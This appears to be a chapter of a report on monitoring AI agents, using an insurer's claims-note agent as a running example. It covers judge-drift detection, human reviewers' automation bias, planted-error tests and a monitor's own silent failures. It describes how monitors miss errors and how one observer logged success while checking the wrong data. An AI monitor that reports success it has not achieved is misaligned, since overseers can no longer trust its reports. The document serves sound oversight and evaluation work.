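So far the evidence has come from experts, but many companies rely on a judge for most of their daily scores. A falling score may then mean that the agent has become worse, or that the judge's supplier has released a stricter version. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a monitor that separates the two. It has four parts:

- A cheap judge scores every item.
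- A strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random sample, 30% in the main tests.
- The monitor runs a separate e-process for each combination of stratum and quality, such as the accuracy of summaries from one forum.
- The strong judge regularly rescores items from an anchor set, whose labels people assigned before the monitoring began.

The cheap judge's scores serve as predictions of the strong judge's scores, and the strong judge's sample corrects them. For each combination, the e-process accumulates evidence against the claim that the strong judge's average is no more than 0.05 below its healthy level, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li slightly worsened the answers in one stratum, a monitor that pooled all strata never detected the change, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of the items. With separate strata and the same sample, the monitor detected it in 73%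 of runs.

A worse agent cannot affect the old summaries in the anchor set, so only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human labels. After every fifth item, Li's monitor has the strong judge rescore one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. It computes *g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies the stake by

1 + *b* · (*g*₀ − *g*)

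where *g*₀ is the average of *g* at the start and *b* is the size of the bet, based only on earlier results. If the judge and the people agreed on average at the start, *g*₀ is 0.5. A judge that now scores an anchor 0.2 below its human label has a *g* of 0.4, and a bet of 1 multiplies the stake by 1.1. This process detects a judge that has become stricter, and a second one with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

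A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new summaries, so it can set off the main alarm before the monitor has rescored enough anchors. Li therefore adds a waiting period called the guard window. The monitor attributes the main alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before it or within a set number of items after it. Otherwise, the monitor attributes the main alarm to the agent.

Li tested this on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. People had rated each summary for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The cheap judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. To make the judge stricter, Li told the same model to penalise every error it noticed and to choose the lower score when in doubt, which reduced the average scores by 0.10 to 0.23. The table gives the verdicts for 60 runs of each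 kind with a guard window of 300 items.

| What Li changed | No alarm | Agent blamed | Judge blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Summaries became worse | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| Judge became stricter | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Li reports that the monitor gave the correct verdict for the stricter prompt in 240 of 240 cases, but the detailed results show only 120 such runs (the last two rows), all counted as correct. In half of those runs, the summaries had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there because the main alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. A company that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real decline in its agent.

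The monitor was slightly less accurate on a second dataset of 1,498 AI assistant replies, where the stricter prompt changed the scores less. It attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with the same guard window, and in 91 with a window of 50 items. The number of anchors mattered more. In another test on the summaries, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used a guard window of 50. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 58 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every five items, it made this mistake in five runs.

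A more lenient judge is harder to detect. When Li replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored summaries 0.03 to 0.07 higher on average, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs, typically after about 555 items. It never attributed the change to the agent, but this is weak evidence that it can distinguish a changed judge from a worse agent, because the main process tests only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. In the other ten runs, the monitor missed the change, and the judge's higher scores could have concealed a decline in the summaries.

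Li also compared the anchor e-process with a rolling-window z-test run at the 5% level after every new anchor score, which Li describes as standard industry practice. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the assistant replies and 67% on the summaries, while the e-process did so in 3% of runs on both. Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a method related to CUSUM, and set its threshold using 60 additional runs without a change. It had few false alarms too, but it detected the more lenient judge in only 40% of runs on the summaries and 8% on the replies.

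### Costs and limits of the anchor set

With the shorter guard window, the monitor costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the strong judge's sample for about 0.30 and the anchors for about 0.20. With a window of 300 items, the relative cost on summaries is up to 0.73. A setting with a relative cost of 0.21 misses most declines in the agent's performance.

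At the insurer's scale, the saving hardly matters. At Li's prices, having the strong judge score all 1,000 notes would cost $1.56 a day, and a factor of 0.64 would reduce this to $1.00. Claims calls are longer than the texts Li used, but even at ten times the price the insurer would save less than $6 a day. The experts' time costs more. At ten minutes each, 200 anchors would take 33 hours to label, and the insurer would have to repeat some of that work when its standards change.

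The study has a single author, covers two datasets and replays scores that Li had already collected. Both changes of judge involved real models and prompts, but Li made them on purpose. Li also created the declines in the summaries by selecting, in one stratum, summaries that the strong judge had rated poorly and the cheap judge well. Real declines may be more gradual, or may affect errors that the strong judge also misses. Every run had its change at item 300, so the study doesn't show how quickly the e-processes would react after a year without change. The monitor pools all anchors, which makes it slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one type of item.

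Li acknowledges that the anchor labels can go out of date when the standard changes, and recommends relabelling them from time to time. The insurer's rule change causes a larger problem, because neither process raises an alarm if nobody gives the strong judge the new limit. The judge's scores on new notes do not fall, and its scores on the anchors still match the old labels. Only the experts' reviews can then reveal the rise in errors. The chart for water damage would raise an alarm after about four days, provided the experts use the 30-day limit.

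## How human review is designed and what reviewers miss

The chart for water damage works only if the experts who supply its counts notice which notes are wrong. In experiments, people who check AI-written text miss many of its errors. The number of errors that an insurer's reviewers miss will depend partly on how the insurer organises their work.

### Three jobs

Companies use "human review" for at least three jobs. A claims handler may *check* a note before acting on it, an expert may *audit* a sample of notes to measure the error rate, and someone who knows the business well may *browse* the notes for anything that looks odd.

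| | Checking before use | Auditing a sample | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The handler who decides the claim | Senior handlers with no part in the claim | Someone with a wide view, such as the head of claims policy |
| What they see | The note, and the transcript if they open it | The note, transcript, business records and current rulebook | Many notes together, with the outcomes of the claims |
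| What it can catch | An error in this claim, before the insurer acts on it | A rise in the error rate, and the strata where it occurs | A kind of error that nobody has defined |
| What it cannot do | Measure the error rate | Correct the notes outside the sample | Measure a rate, or guarantee to find anything |

Handlers' corrections are a poor measure of the error rate. If handlers correct eight notes a day, the agent may have made eight errors or 40. If the number then falls to five, the notes may have improved, or the handlers may have become busier.

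A reader who knew the project well found most of the silent failures in Wu's system by browsing. At the insurer, the head of claims policy would expect the number of late water-damage claims to jump after the limit falls from 60 days to 30. If the notes show no jump, the head of policy can tell that something is wrong without finding a single wrong note.

### Which notes the auditors read

Auditors find errors fastest among the 65 notes that the judge flags each day, since about one in four of these is wrong. But auditors who read only these notes learn nothing about the other 935.

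| | Before the rule change | After, if the judge sees only the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes | 65, of which 16 are wrong | 65, of which 17 are wrong |
| Unflagged notes | 935, of which 4 are wrong | 935, of which 23 are wrong |

Someone who reads only the flagged notes would hardly notice the change, so the auditors also need a random sample of all the notes, drawn by a program that ignores the flags. If they read 50 random notes a day, about 47 will be unflagged. Over 20 working days that adds up to about 935 unflagged notes, as many as the agent writes in one day. The auditors would find about 4 wrong notes among them before the rule change and about 23 after it.

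The smaller of these numbers is still imprecise, because four errors in 935 notes are consistent with one to ten missed errors a day. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

A random sample contains few notes from any single stratum, so the auditors should add extra notes from the strata where errors cost the most. They then have to weight the results. Suppose that after the rule change they add 25 water-damage notes to the 50 random notes. The random notes contain about 2 errors and the extra ones 5 or 6, so about 10% of the 75 notes are wrong, although the true rate is 4%. The correct estimate is

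overall rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

where *W* is a stratum's share of all notes and *p* is the error rate among the notes that the auditors read from it. Here that gives 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4%.

A third part of the sample consists of flagged notes. The auditors use these to measure what share of the flags is right, so the engineers can see whether false flags are wasting the handlers' time. The insurer needs the random notes to tell how many errors the judge misses, but a manager may want to drop them when the auditors are short of time, because 49 out of 50 are correct.

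### What people miss when they check AI text

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI drafts. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers examined whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies in the simulation.

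The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately correct the errors. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

If the range of 13 to 15 refers to the individual drafts, only 25% to 35% of the physicians fixed any given error. Handlers who did equally well would correct five to seven of the insurer's 20 wrong notes a day. This is only a rough guide, because the study had few participants and only four flawed drafts. Doctors may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts in the experiment were wrong, compared with 2% of the insurer's notes. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as screening luggage X-rays, miss a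 target more often when it is rare, and the same may be true of handlers checking notes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on automated output *automation bias*.

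Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine tested online marketplace workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies without evidence of the bias. However, the physicians in Biro's experiment were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

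Errors also get past the checks in real clinics. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, collected reports of AI scribe mistakes that patients had found in their own records. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a scan summary containing the phrase "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a serious nerve condition, which the AI tool recorded as "demyelination". These reports don't give an error rate, and patients can find only the errors they recognise.

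The insurer's charts raise alarms later when auditors miss errors. Suppose the auditors notice only 60% of the wrong notes. In a random sample of 50, they then find 0.6 errors a day before the rule change and 1.2 after it. The count still doubles, so a chart set up for these numbers can still detect the change, but it takes about 20 days instead of 12. The chart for water damage takes seven days instead of four.

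### How an auditor should read a note

Since people correct less when it takes effort, the insurer should make it easy to find the evidence and mark an error. The audit screen can show the transcript and the current rulebook beside the space for the note. For the caller who found a leak on 3 May, the auditor would work in this order:

1. Read the transcript and the business records while the note is still hidden.
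2. Write down the facts that the specification requires: discovery on 3 May, report on 17 June, a limit of 30 days and therefore a late claim, and a house that had stood empty for ten weeks.
3. Open the note and mark each of these facts as correct, wrong or missing.
4. Mark every sentence of the note as right or wrong.
5. Look at the judge's verdict, and record any disagreement with it.

Writing the list first commits the auditor to an answer before the agent's version can influence it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests language models, but it also summarises earlier research on people and reports that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues ran one experiment of this type, listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in which they gave people incorrect AI suggestions about nutrition. The list also helps the auditor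 catch omissions, which *For the record* notes can be particularly hard to spot.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who label a whole summary tend to accept it if it is mostly right, so the auditor marks individual sentences.

The judge's verdict comes last because it can mislead auditors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people follow an automated aid's incorrect advice and overlook problems it did not flag. An auditor who knows that the judge passed a note may be less likely to count the 45 days. Frequent false alarms, however, make people trust an aid less. Three quarters of the judge's flags are false, so auditors who see them may soon dismiss them all.

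A program can avoid both problems by mixing random notes, extra notes from costly strata and flagged notes in one queue, without labeling which is which. If auditors read 50 random notes, 25 extra ones and 25 flagged ones, seven or eight of the 100 will be wrong on an ordinary day. Auditors also see errors more often this way.

Handlers, by contrast, need to see the flags before they act on a note, and explaining a flag can help or harm. *Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the moment in the call when the policyholder mentions the empty house takes seconds to check, while a paragraph in which the judge argues that the note is incomplete takes much longer and may persuade the handler without being checked.

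### Planted errors and second readings

An insurer can test its auditors much as it tests a judge. Someone outside the audit team takes a correct note, changes or removes one fact, and puts the altered note in the audit queue. A program records whether the auditor marks the error and keeps the altered copy away from handlers and the payment system.

If the insurer plants five errors a day, it will have planted 100 after 20 working days. If the auditors find 80 of them, their measured sensitivity is 80%, and the true value is probably between about 71% and 87%. If they report an error rate of 1.6% in the random sample and rarely mark a correct note as wrong, the corrected rate is 1.6% / 0.8, or 2%.

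This correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A clumsy edit is easier to notice, so the planted errors should copy real mistakes from the reference set and include omissions. The insurer should also record results for each type of error, because auditors who find nearly all the wrong dates but only half of the missing facts could still score 80% overall. People who know some errors are planted may read more carefully, which is useful in an audit. But their score is then weak evidence of how well the handlers catch errors, because handlers check notes under time pressure and aren't being tested.

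Having two auditors read the same notes independently gives another estimate of what they miss. Suppose again that two people each find 4 wrong notes among 100, and that only 2 of these are the same. If every note they marked is really wrong, they have found 6 between them. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's errors, so the second auditor's own 4 are probably about half of the total:

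estimated total = 4 × 4 / 2 = 8

Both auditors therefore probably missed the same two wrong notes. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will usually be too low because errors that are hard for one auditor to spot tend to be hard for the other. If both auditors believe that the limit is still 60 days, they will both accept all 20 of the new errors. Planting errors would not reveal this problem if the person planting them believed the same.

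Assuming ten minutes for each note, as for the reference set, the audit needs the following staff time:

| Part of the audit | Notes a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | 8.3 |
| Extra notes from costly strata | 25 | 4.2 |
| Flagged notes | 25 | 4.2 |
| Second readings | 10 | 1.7 |
| Planted errors | 5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 115 | 19.2 |

That is work for nearly three people. An insurer that can't staff this could start with 25 random notes a day, which take about four hours, and accept slower alarms. Careful checking by the handlers takes much more time, because it covers every note. According to *For the record*, clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that speed, the handlers would spend 75 hours a day on 1,000 notes.

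### Social workers and their AI notes

Social workers in Britain already check AI-written records under such pressure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project, which led to the February 2026 report *Scribe and Prejudice*, examined how they use AI transcription tools to turn recorded conversations into official documents. The researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law.

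Several news reports describe all 39 people as social workers. But Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the report, said at the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most of the interviews were with social workers and the others were with senior managers and with experts from industry and academia.

One social worker told the researchers that a tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed the error and removed it, but reviewers missed others. According to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one interviewee had seen a child's file that contained wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat because a colleague had not proofread the text properly.

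Some social workers checked every line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. None of those interviewed said that AI errors remained in their own records, because they were confident they had caught them, but some had seen such errors in colleagues' records. Reviewers may sincerely believe they caught everything because they don't know about the errors they missed, so an insurer cannot learn how well its handlers check notes by asking them.

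The interviews show that invented content can enter official records, but not how often this happens. Bruff said the frequency is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. The sample is also small and consists largely of people who use the tools, most of whom were enthusiastic about them.

Reviewers who read one record at a time will miss some errors. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) mentions a separate study in which some models consistently played down women's health needs, compared with men's, in summaries of care records. A summary that calls a woman's needs moderate may look reasonable until somebody compares it with summaries for similar men. Auditors can find this pattern by treating women and men as separate strata. The insurer could do the same for callers with different accents, because some transcription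 tools work less well for people who don't speak standard English.

### Is human review a real safeguard?

Those involved in the social work study mostly agreed that social workers are responsible for checking the text, but differed on how much checking this requires. Bruff asked whether the blame for a harmful error should fall on the social worker alone, on the wider system, or partly on the companies that build the models.

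Supporters of human review can cite *For the record*, which reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who took part in the conversation can also remember things that no automatic check has access to, as the case of the invented suicidal thoughts shows. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that staff there must edit every note and take responsibility for it. He said staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average and that records had become more detailed.

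Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who is critical of how councils use AI tools, accepts that a carefully used tool may produce notes as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. But her *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) emphasises that front-line staff are taking on risks that originate in the models and that staff may be unable to assess or correct. Nobody knows how much checking is enough, and if a council uses the saved time for more cases, its staff have less time to check.

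CASCAIDr adds that checking takes work, and that accountability is increasingly falling on exhausted people without matching support. On this view, a signature protects the organisation more than the client, because a social worker who signs a false record could face professional or legal consequences even though the employer chose the tool and set the workload.

Telling people that a human checked an AI summary can make a care assessment seem fairer to them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed carers in England. As Meers explained at the webinar, the researchers randomly assigned them to read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, with an AI summary that a social worker checked, or with an AI summary and no mention of a check. The carers rated the third version much lower on almost every question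 about fairness. Those who read about a check weren't told how thorough it was, so an organisation could win trust with a check that catches very little.

The strongest evidence for review, the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, comes from speech recognition. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's errors usually read well. Biro's experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, and most of the physicians in it let errors through. Morgan's rule has a similar weakness, because a social worker can comply by changing a comma. His managers add another layer of quality control, but he said the aim is to make sure that records are personal and don't look AI-written, which wouldn't catch a wrong date.

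How well human review guards against mistakes depends on whether reviewers have enough time and can see the source. The organisation can estimate how many mistakes they catch by regularly planting errors in the notes they review. If it records only that somebody signed each note, it has no evidence that the review catches any mistakes.

Official bodies have begun to place more of the responsibility on organisations. On 20 November 2026 the British government published its first guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care. The guidance applies to England and is not legally binding (News Anyway, *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care*, 2026). In the government's announcement, one of its chief social workers says that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI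 guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026). The announcement also praises a pilot in Swindon that cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, but it gives no figure for errors in the assessments.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, expects the firms it supervises to have human oversight, defined triggers for escalating a problem, and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

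The insurer's handlers could catch the error in the claim of 17 June. They know the limit is 30 days, and the note gives both dates, so a handler who counts the days can see that the claim is late. But nobody counts them if the payment system reads "notified in time" directly, and a handler with two minutes for each note may not count them either. Blaming that handler for the payment would not correct the agent's rules page, which gives the limit as 60 days.

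## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

On most days, the insurer's monitor should raise no alarm, but it would also raise none if a program had stopped sending it notes or if one of its checks compared every note with an empty file. *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu's October 2026 follow-up to the study of 22 incidents, reports that 67 checks in Wu's system had been running empty commands for months. It also describes an alarm that was supposed to go off when no language model was available, but that searched the log for a phrase no program had ever written there. The alarm passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

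### Feeding the monitor known errors

To tell a quiet day from a broken monitor, somebody has to give the monitor errors and see whether it reports them.

| Test | Example at the insurer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a past incident | Send an old note that says "no earlier claims" after a failed search | A later change has broken a check that used to work |
| Insert a known error | Change "late" to "notified in time" in a copy of a correct note | A check misses an error it should catch |
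| Disable a check | Turn off the date check and send the same copy again | The date check does nothing, and another check flagged the note |
| Run without authority | Log the flags for a month without holding any notes | The monitor raises too many false alarms |

If a note still gets a flag after an engineer turns off the date check, the date check may be useless, or a second check may catch the same error. The engineer can find out which is true by turning the date check back on and turning off the second check.

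Judges have often missed inserted errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which judges, on average, missed the errors in more than half of 2,400 altered answers. Current judges may do better, but the result also depends on how the insurer makes the errors. Each copy should contain only one error, because several are easier to catch. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), one model caught 57% of the answers with a single marked error and 96% of those with three or more. Someone also has to check that the error is there. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert errors into summaries, and the researchers read 20 pairs of each kind in every run because the model sometimes returned a short summary unchanged.

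To test for a context error, the insurer can keep the note the same and change the rule. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses a similar method for question answering. A model rewrites the source passages so that a correct answer becomes wrong, and a check then confirms that no passage still supports the old answer. An engineer at the insurer could take a correct note from May about a leak reported on day 45 and give the checker a rulebook in which the 30-day limit already applies. The checker's label for "notified in time" should change from "supported" to "contradicted".

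The test also needs reworded notes that are still correct, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every inserted error. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines changes that should alter a judge's verdict with rewordings that should not. Rewording can itself introduce mistakes, so *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) automatically checked its reworded summaries for contradictions.

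Even carefully planted errors can make a monitor look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld every answer with an error of the kinds that rule-based checks covered, and 70% to 90% of those that judge-based checks covered. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a wrong answer from the model than a correct one.

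*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, describes a compromise in which researchers create conditions that make errors likely and let the model make its own errors. The insurer could run a copy of its agent with an outdated rules page, or with a claims database that returns nothing, and use the incorrect notes it writes to test the monitor.

### An observer built from past incidents

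People had found most of the silent failures in Wu's system by reading its output, so Wu built an "observer", a program that does part of this reading every morning. It applies five fixed rules that Wu derived from past incidents.

| What the rule looks for | Incident behind it |
|---|---|
| Error codes, status messages or alert marks in a text for the user | The error page that became a "platform crisis" |
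| Blogs or social media posts introduced with phrases such as "research shows" | Unlabelled material that a model treated as fact |
| Exact phrases from earlier fabrications | The announcement of a release that had not happened |
| Claims that one thing "is essentially" another, with no label for the strength of the evidence | Forced analogies that a digest presented as insights |
| Repeated filler, headings without text, and fields that contain only separators | The leftover headings sent out as a weekly review |

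If a rule fires, a judge reads the text and has to quote its evidence. A program then discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text. If no quotation is left, the program treats the text as clean. The observer needs this safeguard because it once flagged an intact report as truncated after reading only the first 2,000 characters, which ended in the middle of a word.

The quotation requirement stops a judge from inventing evidence, but a real quotation can still support a wrong verdict. A judge using the old limit could correctly quote "late" from the insurer's note and wrongly call it an error. The requirement would also block reports of omissions, because omitted facts don't appear in the note. An insurer that copied the design would therefore have to let the judge quote the transcript too.

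Wu labelled 24 past incidents by whether the observer could have detected them. Three were fully detectable and five were partly detectable, for instance because the false content appeared in a live chat that the observer doesn't read. The other 16 left no false text. In some, a program had stopped without a message, and in others, somebody had forgotten to install a program. Similarly, a monitor at the insurer that reads only notes would miss a call if the agent never wrote a note about it.

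Wu tested the rules on 14 texts, without the judge.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a pattern known from past incidents | 6 | 6 |
| Sound | 4 | 0 |
| False, with a new pattern | 4 | 0 |

For each of the six known patterns, Wu disabled the rule meant to catch it, and the monitor then missed the text. The rules therefore work on the patterns Wu wrote them for. The absence of false positives on the four sound texts is weaker evidence, because rules that wrongly flag half of all sound texts would still pass all four about 6% of the time. The new patterns included an invented conference acceptance and an error message retold without its code. The judge might have caught them, but it normally receives only texts that a rule has flagged, so it would not have received these.

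The observer then ran without authority for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and flagged nothing. In a run just before this, it had mistaken a repeated star rating for filler in about ten sources. Wu fixed this at once because the false alarm would have recurred every day.

In the live period that followed, the observer's verdicts could lower quality scores and alert the operator. It issued none in 12 recorded days, and the judge never ran. The precision of a monitor is the share of its alarms that are right:

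precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

With no alarms, this is 0 / 0, which is undefined. The 12 days show that the observer didn't overwhelm its operator with false alarms, but not that it can catch a new failure. *FACTWASH* (2026), which tests a tool for spotting AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, has the same problem, because nobody can measure how well the tool catches a failure where that failure is rare.

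By 5 October the observer had run for another 56 days without issuing a verdict. During that time it missed an error that the operator noticed on 18 August. A nightly digest contained an invented credibility label and had moved a social media source into a more trusted class. None of the five rules covered this, so Wu wrote a sixth the same day.

### The observer's own failures

The observer had ten silent failures before the study ended. For five days it searched the wrong location, scanned three disabled jobs, and logged success. Its tests added invented failures to the live record about three times a day for about two months. On its first live day, its program prepared the input for the quality score before adding the verdicts, so the verdicts could not affect the score, contrary to the claim in the report. It also twice raised a false alarm that a working filter was letting duplicates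 through.

In ordinary operation, the observer caught none of the ten failures, though one of its comments gave a person a clue to the first. People found them by auditing the code, investigating the data or doubting the observer's reports. The paper's first draft listed eight, and comparing it with the change log turned up two more. In September, an audit found an eleventh, in which the observer read only the last entry from any source that produced several a day.

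Wu warned in the earlier study that a judge can fail in every way that the system it judges can. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about monitors that are themselves agents, and calls for designs in which the monitor and the agent fail independently. At the insurer, a checker that reads the limit from the agent's rules page does not fail independently of the agent.

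### Criteria fixed in advance

People who have built a monitor want it to succeed, which can influence when they call it ready. Before reading the data from the trial run, Wu therefore wrote down three conditions for giving the observer authority:

- No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
- The observer has made at least one real catch, or has flagged nothing.
- Days without a flag cost almost nothing in calls to a model.

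Wu also set rules for analysing the live period and promised to publish the result even if the observer caught nothing. The rules excluded the first live day because its record did not yet include the observer's mode. They also barred Wu from reporting "100% precision" after a period with no alarms. A check before the switch to live mode was used showed that it was not connected. Without that check, the observer would have stayed in trial mode while everyone believed it was live.

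An observer that can never raise an alarm would also meet all three conditions. The replayed incidents rule this out only for known patterns. An insurer could add a fourth condition, that the monitor must catch a set share of inserted errors its builders have not seen. It is also unclear when Wu froze the analysis rules. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* says in its summary that this happened before the live period opened, but elsewhere gives the date as 31 July, five days after the observer went live. The rules' value therefore depends on Wu not having looked at the first results before freezing them.

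The study has the same main weaknesses as the earlier one. It covers a single system, and Wu and Claude built the observer and also judged the results. The code and test cases are public, so others can repeat the tests on the 14 texts. The review by Naveed and colleagues found that live evaluations of any kind are scarce, but this one provides little evidence of how a similar observer would perform at an insurer.

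### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose the insurer's 30-day limit applies from 1 June, and the chart for water damage raises an alarm on 4 June. The alarm could be false, and the notes that triggered it are a biased sample, because the chart raises an alarm on unusually bad days. Two experts therefore read 25 other water-damage notes from the same days, using the current rulebook. They would find three or more wrong notes only about 1% of the time if the error rate were still 2%, but about 94% of the time if it were 22%. At ten minutes a note, this takes just over four hours of work. If the alarm had come from a judge's scores, they would also check the anchor set, in case the judge had changed.

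The experts then sort the wrong notes by stratum and see that nearly all concern leaks reported on days 31 to 60. They take a first estimate of the onset from the chart, using the day after its running sum was last at zero. In the invented run of the chart, that was day 5, the day of the rule change. The experts can confirm the date by checking a few notes from before and after it, since the agent used to get nearly all the notes in this narrow stratum right and now gets them all wrong.

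The date helps identify the cause if somebody has logged every change to the prompt, the model, the tools and the rules. An engineer can then rerun the agent on the saved inputs for one wrong note, changing one thing at a time. The agent still writes "notified in time" with an older model, but it writes "late" when the current rulebook replaces its rules page.

Software can't yet do this tracing reliably. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which automatic methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, and the step in only 14.2%. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that the company's AgentRx tool is 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating failures than simply prompting a model.

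The engineer can do a rerun only if the insurer has saved the transcript, the database results, and the exact versions of the rules, prompt and model. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that common software for building agents does not consistently produce the records companies need. An insurer may therefore have to add its own logging before anything goes wrong.

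### Halting the agent or asking a person

Some decisions can't wait until the experts have confirmed the alarm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from September 2025, considers agents that act while nobody is watching. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and then either halts the agent or refers the problem to a person. Three factors determine how much of this an agent needs:

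- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be.
- **Reversibility:** how easily somebody can undo an action.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

The report lists summarising content as a low-stakes activity and starting financial transactions as an irreversible one. The insurer's agent in effect does both, because a handler who reads a note can still correct it, but a note containing "notified in time: yes" starts a payment when the payment system reads it. This suggests halting payments before investigating. On the evening of 4 June, a program can stop automatic payments on water-damage claims. If the alarm is false, some policyholders get their money a day late. For notes that handlers read, warning the handlers is enough until the experts have finished.

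A later article co-written by the report's lead author, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), makes a related distinction. It advises companies to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily, and contrasts an agent that summarises meetings with one that runs compliance checks on loans. An insurer whose agent writes summaries could wrongly group it with the meeting summariser, because the risk depends on how the note is used.

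Once the experts have confirmed the error, the insurer can narrow the restriction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the actions that depend on a held output. The agent can keep writing notes but leave the verdict on timing blank. If handlers count the days on the 100 daily water-damage claims at a minute each, they need less than two hours a day. Writing all 1,000 notes by hand at ten minutes each would take 167 hours a day.

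The agent hasn't changed, so going back to an earlier version would not help. If a new model had raised the error rate everywhere, the insurer could go back to the old one, but it might have to stop the agent until the old model was running again, because there would be no single field to leave blank.

Staff should rehearse these steps. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 260 people at large organisations, reports that 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Among leaders, 62% said automatic rollbacks or emergency switches were in place, compared with 52% of the people who build the agents. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the gap between the two groups is a good reason to test the switch instead of asking a manager whether it exists.

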